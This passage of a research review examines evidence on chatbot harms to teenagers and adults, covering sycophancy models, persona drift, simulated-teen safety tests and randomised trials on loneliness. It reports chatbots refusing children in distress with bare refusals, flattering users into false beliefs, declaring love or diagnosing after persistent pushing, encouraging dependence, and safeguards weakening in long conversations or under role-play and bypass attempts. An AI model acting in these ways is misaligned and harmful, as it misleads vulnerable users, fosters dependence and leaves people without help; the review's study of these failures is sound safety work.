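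In one version of the simulation, the chatbot was allowed to flatter the user but not to state falsehoods. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Even when the chatbot flattered in only one reply out of ten, the simulated user was significantly more likely to become 99% sure of a false belief than with an impartial chatbot.

In the model, this can happen with a chatbot that always flatters the user. If she voices the false belief, the chatbot can offer a true but misleading fact 64% of the time, because only one of its two facts has to mislead. If she voices the true belief, it reports a misleading fact only when both mislead, which is 16% of the time. While she is undecided, the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of what she hears supports it. Three misleading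 facts in a row raise her confidence in it from 50% to 77%, and from there the conversation tends to raise it further.

A filter has nothing to block at any step, because every fact is true and the first misleading one moves her only from 50% to 60%. Warning the user about flattery reduced the problem but did not remove it. For a user who had been warned, the truthful flatterer was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

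The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, which is the model's least realistic feature. A real person can ask a doctor or read a newspaper and learn facts that the chatbot did not select. Someone who has withdrawn from other people has fewer chances to be corrected this way, so isolation could make false beliefs more likely.

When the harm is dependence or isolation, much of what makes a conversation harmful lies outside it. Namvarpour and colleagues describe an approach that distinguishes problematic use from frequent use by its consequences, such as loss of control or the displacement of activities the person values. In message 41, the navigator thanks the teenager for staying to talk instead of visiting a cousin. If the teenager sees the cousin the next day, staying has done very little harm. If this is the tenth invitation they have turned down, it is part of a serious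 problem, but the navigator's message is the same in both cases. The conversations may even appear to be helping, since Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Her* that short-term relief could mask later deterioration in vulnerable users.

### How personal conversation changes the chatbot

Both arguments become stronger if long or personal conversations make a chatbot more agreeable or less careful. Researchers have found such changes, although length is often not the main cause.

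For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

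Models gave more sycophantic answers when they received a memory profile, which summarised what a student's chats revealed about the student. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. When these models received the full chat history instead, it rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in either case, so the effect is avoidable. These results support limiting memory more than capping time, though the students mostly asked for everyday help and had not formed a relationship with the chatbot.

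Personal appeals also affect models' answers within a single conversation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), users repeatedly challenged models' answers over ten turns. The models increasingly adopted the user's view, especially when the challenges drew heavily on personal experience.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in ChatGPT. It said that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a suicidal user to a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published no failure rates, but its admission is still useful evidence because the company can observe far more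 long conversations than outside researchers can and had little to gain from making it.

One possible explanation is that a chatbot's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. A company usually gives its chatbot hidden instructions, which the model processes along with the conversation before each reply. As the conversation gets longer, the instructions become a smaller share of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the experiment used LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, in conversation with itself.

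Fading instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also train a helpful assistant character into the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift away from that character. They instructed three open-weight models, which anyone can download, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded the numerical activity inside each model as it answered questions. They compared the average activity across the roles with the activity when the model answered as itself. The difference defines a scale, the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a reply is to the trained character.

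The researchers next ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end of the scale when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other AI systems played the user.

Drift makes harm more likely but not certain, since a model that leaves its usual character can play an angel as well as a demon. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned a model a role, asked an innocuous question and followed it with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the model complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Models that stayed close to that character very rarely complied.

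The length of the conversation mattered less than one might expect. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. A practical request could bring a drifting model back. Length may still matter indirectly, because people often take time to confide, as the teenager did in spending ten messages steering through a storm before mentioning lunch.

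That test used simulated users and three models well behind the frontier. Later work on newer models complicates the contrast between personal conversation and coding. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 57 real work sessions, mostly coding, and interrupted copies of them with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model in a new session typically replies that it has no preferences, while one deep in a session might name Python. In the main comparison, based on one very long session, 17 of 23 models shifted from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

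The drift appeared early and did not grow as sessions continued. Meaningless text of the same length did not produce it, so length alone was not the cause. The drift also varied widely between models; in a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all. The size of the effect depended heavily on which AI model graded the answers. Stating a favourite programming language is harmless. The study therefore shows that a chatbot's manner can change even during technical work, but not that long coding sessions are dangerous.

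The two studies support limits on a chatbot's role or purpose more than they support limits on time. A two-hour cap allows two hours of therapy-like conversation, and the models in *The Assistant Axis* drifted within 15 turns.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people harmed by chatbot use. They found declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience much more often in longer conversations. The role of length is unclear, because long conversations may weaken the safeguards against such messages, or the messages may keep people talking.

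### Could better filters or training replace scope limits?

The accumulation argument depends on q, the failure rate per turn, which companies can reduce. A service with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would need to cut it a hundredfold to keep the risk over 1,000 turns down to 1%. That would be hard, but several methods could help without ending conversations.

A filter can track risk as it builds, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes. OpenAI has put a similar idea into practice by training ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation, as described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short safety summaries that carry serious concerns into later conversations for a limited time. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm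 and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these percentages do not show how many failures remain.

Better training can reduce the need for a filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. If it failed independently in 5% of them, a user would have about a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten such conversations. However, OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. *SaFeR-Steer* also delayed failures by training on conversations of several turns, though only in small models and across ten turns.

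Developers can also correct drift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues kept a model's internal activity from moving too far from the assistant character. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Ding and colleagues used one short reminder to restore the usual manner of nearly every model they measured. Time caps and format limits are therefore a stopgap against accumulation, useful while filters and training leave q too high.

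Training a chatbot not to encourage false beliefs is easier than filtering out the messages that encourage them. A filter can't detect that a chatbot has presented only the convenient evidence unless it has access to the rest. But in Chandra and colleagues' model, flattery causes the false belief, and when they removed it, the user almost never became convinced of the falsehood. GPT 5.1's stable results in the sycophancy study suggest that developers can make progress in reducing flattery, at least for personal advice.

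Training can reduce dependence only in part. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%, according to The Decoder. A chatbot that follows such rules will not ask a teenager to stay or promise to be there forever. But it will still be patient, interested and available at midnight, which may be enough for some people to prefer it to a relative. A company could remove these qualities through training only by making the chatbot worse for everyone.

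A filter that reads whole conversations cannot reliably detect the problem either, because a teenager might never mention the invitations they turn down. OpenAI's safety summaries are not meant to detect it, since they cover only self-harm and harm to others.

A time cap limits how much of an evening the chatbot takes up without having to detect harm in the conversation. This is the part of the theoretical case that would still hold if filters and training improved. It establishes that a harmless-looking conversation can displace the rest of a person's life, but not that this is common or that two hours is the right limit. Novels and online games can also keep a teenager from visiting a cousin, and the same reasoning would justify rationing those.

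## Tests of chatbots with simulated users

Harms that are plausible in theory can be rare in practice, so researchers test how a chatbot responds when a teenager confides in it or keeps asking for something it has refused. A researcher or an AI model plays the teenager, following a backstory, and clinicians, trained testers or another AI model grade the chatbot's replies.

### Telling a chatbot that the user is a teenager

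*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. An AI model played a teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At chosen moments the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, with the teenager accepting help in one version and turning it down in another. This gave 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations in all.

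Each chatbot went through the scenarios both with no added instructions and with a prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. It also had rules to refuse harmful requests, encourage support from trusted people, and send anyone in immediate danger to emergency or crisis services. A second AI model checked each conversation against 22 safety criteria. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

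| What the criteria cover | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Acute harm, such as suicide risk, self-harm or abuse | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries, such as not diagnosing | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Relational safety (romance and emotional dependence) | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the scenario's versions, of which there are about nine, so the rates overstate the risk in a single conversation. If the versions were independent, a 6% chance of failure in each would produce the overall 43%. The versions share their opening messages, so the true chance is probably higher than 6%. In versions where the teenager accepted an offer of help, chatbots without the prompt failed 19.9% of the time.

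The prompt helped most where it specified something for the chatbot to avoid. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. Failures to respond to hints of suicide stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. A chatbot has to recognise a hint of suicide before it can respond, whereas it can obey a rule against declaring love without working out anything about the user.

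Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they generated before replying, which gives some idea of where they went wrong. In the opening exchange, the reasoning mentioned nearly every detail that clinicians had marked as important, but treated only 69% of them as a safety concern. Chatbots failed in 66% of cases when they did not recognise the risk in their reasoning, and still failed in 58% when they recognised it but did not plan every step that the criterion required. When they planned every step, they failed in 14%. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. Saved reasoning can leave out things that influence a reply, so these figures are approximate.

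As Mock and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained no rule against diagnosis, and chatbots that received it still failed the criterion on diagnosing mental illness in 60% of cases. An explicit rule might lower that rate. Complying with California's ban on chatbots diagnosing children, due in 2027, will require a more effective measure than this prompt.

Even the improvement on dependence was partial. To pass fully, a chatbot had to both avoid encouraging dependence and help reduce it. Full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%, because most chatbots that stopped failing met only part of the criterion. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time, less often than the average chatbot did with it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4% of the time.

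Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no actual teenager checked them. The AI grader matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those matches were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 replies that both the grader and the clinicians scored, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians also disagreed with each other, for instance about how far a chatbot should probe for dangers that the teenager has not raised. The researchers connected directly to the models, so the results don't reflect the age checks and parental alerts that a company adds to its app.

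### The same split in ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) found a similar pattern in a finished product. Testers at the institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered mainly to teenagers, about half before OpenAI launched the teen version in August and half afterwards.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, as it had before the launch. It was less reliable when a tester only implied a romance. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the user's partner. In one violent role-play, it declined to take part, then narrated the scene in the next sentence.

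The launch barely changed how ChatGPT talked about its relationship with the user. The testers repeated 168 prompts about topics such as friendship and feelings, and most of the replies were much the same as before. When a tester mentioned friends who thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it said both before and after the launch that they didn't have to stop. The prompt in *SAFE-Teen* had a large effect, but Mock and colleagues were comparing rules with no rules. The institute was comparing two sets of rules, because OpenAI already had rules for under-18s before August.

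Crisis responses were the main failure. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a referral to a hotline, a professional or another source of help. The institute required ChatGPT to give one in 95% of these cases, but it did so in 77% before the launch and 74% after it. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. But ChatGPT urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of cases, up from 87%, and named a hotline in 58% of replies about substance use, up from 4%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model during those weeks, so the new version did not necessarily cause any of these changes.

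These were mostly failures to act. The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. A stricter content filter would not have fixed a reply that was kind and sensible but left out the hotline.

### Parent alerts and time settings

OpenAI offers alerts to parents as a fallback for such cases. The institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself.

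Alerts did arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Two more came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the subject, on an account that received 251 prompts calling for a crisis response. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, they would miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and mentions suicide for the first time.

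OpenAI disputed the result, saying that most of the testing may have "begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and added this to its help pages. The institute checked and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. OpenAI's objection may explain some of the missing alerts but not all of them, and it doesn't apply to the missing hotlines or the friendly language. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which gives it less reason to criticize the company unfairly, though it also campaigns for laws on chatbots.

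The testers also tried settings that restrict when or how a teenager uses ChatGPT. Quiet Hours closed the app completely, and the testers got back in only by changing the device's time zone. Study Hours was much weaker because it relies on a tag added to each message to call up the tutoring mode, and a teenager can delete the tag. Once the tag was deleted, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts over three hours, spread across several chats, saw none. A limit like this doesn't require judging what messages say, but it can still fail if the company measures the length of each chat instead of total use.

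### Does persistence matter, or length?

The chatbots broke several rules when the simulated teenager kept asking. In one *SAFE-Teen* conversation, a 14-year-old asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say that it loved them. It refused, then said it as pretence, refused again, and said it without qualification in its tenth reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 told a 16-year-old that nobody could diagnose them from a chat, but said in its seventh reply that they probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither chatbot had been given the teen prompt.

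Mock and colleagues continued the same conversation in different ways, which let them measure the effect of such pressure. Without the prompt, when a teenager pushed back against a limit instead of accepting it, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness, 11.9 on helping with substance misuse and 9.7 on medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 9.9, 4.0 and 7.7 points. The prompt did more when a teenager turned down help from other people, which raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it.

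The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, also tested ChatGPT's safeguards with simulated children. In its report, *Safety Not Found*, the group judged 41% of the responses harmful, and 82% when testers used simple bypass techniques, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The harmful responses included a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Parents almost never received an alert.

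These results are hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that ChatGPT rarely supplied harmful instructions. The two groups asked different questions and set their own standards for harm, and testers who look for ways around a refusal will find more failures than testers working through a fixed list. The Center also has an interest in the outcome, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. In that 2025 research, the group, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. OpenAI said at the time that it was still working on the chatbot's responses, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

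A user who keeps asking also makes the conversation longer, so the effects of persistence and length are easy to confuse. *SAFE-Teen* helps separate them, because the teenager who pushes back and the one who gives in start from the same point in the same conversation. Its results show that persistence matters. To show that length matters too, a tester would have to ask the same question at the start of a conversation and again after an hour of harmless chat.

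Persistence could take effect before a time cap ends the session. At five minutes per exchange, the declaration of love would come after 50 minutes, within the one-hour session that California will allow.

Evidence from real users also leaves it unclear whether longer conversations are riskier. Deng and colleagues had 102 adults talk for a week to role-play companions modelled on popular Character.AI characters, and ran all 17,305 exchanges through an automated filter. On average, the first flagged exchange came between 13% and 46% of the way through a day's conversation, depending on the day and the group of users, and the last between 51% and 93%. The researchers conclude that risky content tends to emerge after a relationship has built up. But flagged exchanges scattered at random would produce a similar pattern. If four fall at random points in a conversation, the first will come on average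 20% of the way through and the last 80%. Over the week, flagged harassment fell from about 8% of exchanges to 4%, and flagged violence from 12% to 9%.

Flagged content was also a poor guide to who was struggling. The filter flagged 24% of exchanges with participants who scored low on depression, loneliness and anxiety, but only 6% to 12% of exchanges with the three groups that were more troubled. Some of the flagged content was clearly fiction, such as a sword fight with a villain. Blocking all flagged content would interrupt people who were coping well more often than people who were struggling.

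The results by character role were more informative. Mentors and supportive friends improved users' mood in every group over the few minutes between surveys. Romantic companions slightly lowered it in the most distressed group, but the change was small enough to be chance, and participants had chosen their own characters. This weakly supports restricting romantic characters and gives no reason to restrict friendly ones. The study also reports a significant rise in depression scores (p = 0.04) among ten mildly distressed participants in the week after they stopped. This evidence of later harm is weaker than it appears, because the test statistic printed beside the p-value, 1.05, would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

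### When a refusal leaves a child worse off

Many safety tests count a refusal as a pass. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) questioned this by interviewing 19 social workers, therapists and other professionals who work with young people. Each professional looked at two or three messages from a simulated child in trouble, with two chatbot replies to each, and judged whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off.

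The professionals thought a bare refusal could do harm. One described a child who has always felt alone, finally asks for support and gets none. That child would learn that "you can never reach out for any type of support". The professionals were just as critical of replies that met a request without acknowledging the danger. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot only helped with the gifts.

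They preferred replies that named the danger, asked about the situation and directed the child to a person who could help. They agreed less on the details. Some wanted chatbots to recommend local services, while others worried about asking a child for their location. One warned that a teenager who doesn't see a relationship as abusive will not call a sexual-assault hotline, even if the chatbot provides the number.

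These are experts' predictions about single replies, and the researchers picked contrasting pairs of replies. Nobody observed what a child did next. Still, the professionals have watched many young people decide whether to ask for help, and their view shows a weakness in how testers count referrals. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them. A teenager who sees the same hotline under every answer may stop reading it.

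The professionals also valued questions, which ChatGPT for Teens has largely stopped asking. Before the launch, nearly all replies to crisis prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger; afterwards, 13% did. Asking fewer questions might make a chatbot less engaging, as a rule against dependence would require, but a teenager who has just described an injury needs someone to ask how bad it is.

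The same problem applies to scope limits, since a homework tutor that politely declines to discuss a breakup is still refusing. A test that counts every refusal as safe would give its best score to a product that cannot respond to distress. *SAFE-Teen* avoids this by counting a missed response to danger as a failure.

### From failure rates to actual risk

None of these tests measures how often real users meet a failure, because the people who write the scenarios choose difficult ones. Suppose chatbots mishandle half of all veiled references to suicide. If one in 500 conversations with teenagers contains such a reference, chatbots mishandle one in 1,000 of those conversations. If only one in 50,000 does, they mishandle one in 100,000. Tests with simulated users can help estimate how often chatbots mishandle these references, but only records of real use can show how often the references occur.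 Failing a test criterion also doesn't necessarily mean that a user would be harmed, since a teenager who receives no hotline number may already have it or may tell a parent anyway.

Few tests compare a product that restricts conversation with one that does not. *SAFE-Teen* comes close because it ran the same models with and without a relationship limit, but its prompt also changed several other things. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) found, in more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, that the apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots. These apps have a narrower purpose than ChatGPT, but they still let the user talk freely. A narrower purpose may help in other ways. According to the report, when testers made explicit disclosures to mental-health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone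 call within 15 minutes.

A better comparison would build several products on the same model: open chat, open chat with a ban on romance and friendship, open chat with a one-hour session limit, a guided story and a homework tutor. The same simulated teenagers would use each product. Their problems and goals would be set in advance, but their messages would not be scripted, because users choosing between branches in a story can't send the same messages as users in a chat. A few would be in crisis, others would gradually start to confide, and most would want something ordinary. Graders would count harmful replies, missed chances to direct someone to help, and harmless requests blocked by the product's restrictions.

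Such a test does not need to be large. If open chat produced harm in 10% of conversations and a restricted product in 5%, about 435 independent conversations with each would detect the difference 80% of the time. Conversations that share a scenario are not fully independent, so more would be needed, but Mock and colleagues ran more than 32,000. The comparison would still provide little evidence about dependence or displacement, because a program playing a teenager does not grow attached to a chatbot or open another app when the session ends.

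## Randomised experiments with people

Simply comparing heavy and light users cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely, lonely people seek out chatbots, or both. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of conversation, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the conversations.

### Assigning the type of conversation

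Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, came close to testing a scope limit directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, and to text or voice. The non-personal condition was roughly like using a chatbot that avoids private matters. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

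Early results, from March 2025, seemed to count against topic limits. According to the MIT Media Lab, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less emotional dependence and problematic use among moderate users. Non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. If that were right, preventing a chatbot from discussing personal matters could make its heaviest users more dependent on it.

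When Fang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, they no longer reported this result and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Any benefit or harm from confining people to non-personal topics was too small for the trial to detect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

The finding about heavy users is the weakest part of the analysis, because the trial randomly assigned the type of conversation but let participants choose how long to talk. People who talk for an hour a day when assigned impersonal subjects may differ from people who do so when assigned open-ended chat, so comparing the heavy users in each group loses much of the benefit of randomisation. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes has the same weakness, and no group in the trial had a time cap. If long conversations make people lonely, a cap should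 help, but if lonely people have long conversations, a cap may only take away some company.

A null result from this trial does not rule out small effects. If participants were split evenly, each type of conversation had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations most of the time. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores normally vary, and a change of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th.) Use was also light, at about 11 messages per person per day, or just over 300,000 in total. The hypothetical 15-year-old and the ship's navigator exchanged 60 in one evening.

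### Restricting warmth, subject and memory

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked with the University of Oxford on a larger trial that did find effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised how hard the chatbot tried to build a relationship, whether the conversations were about emotional matters or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier chats. Relationship limits, topic limits and memory limits restrict these three features respectively.

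The researchers set the chatbot's warmth by adding or subtracting a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. At one extreme the chatbot joked, simulated emotion and confided in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. The table shows differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding chatbot | Emotional instead of political conversations |
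|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The subject of the conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's warmth did. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Much of the reliance may therefore remain under a rule like OpenAI's, which makes a teenager's chatbot less affectionate but lets it discuss any painful subject.

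Memory made little difference, although participants with the personalised version clearly noticed that it remembered them. Personalisation made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but had no effect on their mental health. This result supports memory limits less strongly than the earlier finding that a memory profile can make a chatbot more sycophantic.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder each week when the conversations ended while finding the chatbot less likeable and engaging. They treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, and 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. The figure was the same for emotional conversations compared with political ones. When the two were combined, one more person showed the pattern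 for every 11 people. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and most of these people probably carried on with their lives much as before.

The effects on health were much smaller. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy, about the difference between the 50th and 48th percentiles. This difference may not mean that the emotional conversations did harm. Compared with another 1,506 people who had a single conversation and returned a month later, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off, though people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

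Restricting warmth or subject reduced attachment, but there was little sign in the trial that this made people healthier. Participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. Removing too much warmth made more people feel worse afterwards, 15.8% with the coldest version compared with 2.0% to 3.5% with the others. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, slightly warmer than the typical model released in 2025.

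Participants got used to the relationship-avoiding chatbots. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. A company that judges a new limit on relationship-seeking behaviour by the first week's complaints may overestimate how much users will mind it over time.

### Personal advice without flattery

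In another trial from the Institute, conversations about personal problems had no lasting effect on well-being. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or about their hobbies. The people who discussed problems felt slightly worse immediately afterwards. Two to three weeks later the difference had gone, although about three quarters of them said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people developed signs of depression or anxiety severe enough to call for clinical attention.

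A classifier checked every reply before participants saw it, and the system regenerated any reply the classifier flagged. On later review, 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, close to the rate of one in 1,000 in the earlier worked example. The trial therefore tested the effects of a personal conversation when a content filter is working. The researchers measured no lasting harm from one such conversation, but the theoretical concern is about repeated conversations over time.

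*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that also varied how the chatbot treated people. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those given the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, which accounted for much of the difference in satisfaction.

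A memory limit would not have prevented this, because the researchers erased the chat history after each conversation and participants still felt better understood as the weeks passed. The result supports training chatbots not to flatter, or a rule like New York's that forbids flattery. It does not count against personal conversation as such, because the neutral chatbot discussed the same kinds of subject. Companies have a commercial reason to resist. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot.

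### Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness?

Restricting companion chatbots without a replacement would do harm if they made lonely people feel better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The relief was about as great as from talking to a human stranger. It was temporary, but it appeared in a week-long study as well as after single conversations. The comparison with the assistant implies that users would lose some of this relief if scope limits turned a companion app into a task-based chatbot.

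A trial with first-year students at the University of British Columbia was less favourable to chatbots. Some students texted daily with a randomly chosen student, and others with a chatbot. 404 Media reported that only contact with a human significantly reduced loneliness. According to the review, the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, so some of the benefit may have come from that meeting. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, noted that students have many chances to meet people, and that AI companions might be more useful to isolated elderly adults (UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)).

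Companion chatbots seem to change people's social lives very little over several weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned some people to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others to play word games. After 21 days, the two groups' social health and relationships did not differ significantly. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. But PsyPost described a study in which students who used Replika became less lonely than students who relied on standard psychological support. If the two groups were alike at the start, the chatbot helped.

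A companion chatbot seems to help for an hour, perhaps for a week, and an ordinary classmate probably helps more. The case for a limit therefore depends on what replaces the chatbot. The university trial gave every student in one group somebody to text, whereas a service that switches off its companions provides no replacement.

### Taking AI away

An experiment that takes a chatbot away resembles a restriction more closely than one that gives a new chatbot to people who never asked for it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and paid them to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for 14 days or, as a comparison, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for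 messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported, and the gap in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. They worked about as much as before. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

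About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the participants were not using it as a companion. Of those who commented on changes in their social lives, about 8% said they had asked family or colleagues for things like recipes and ideas that they would normally have got from AI, while 42% noticed little or no change.

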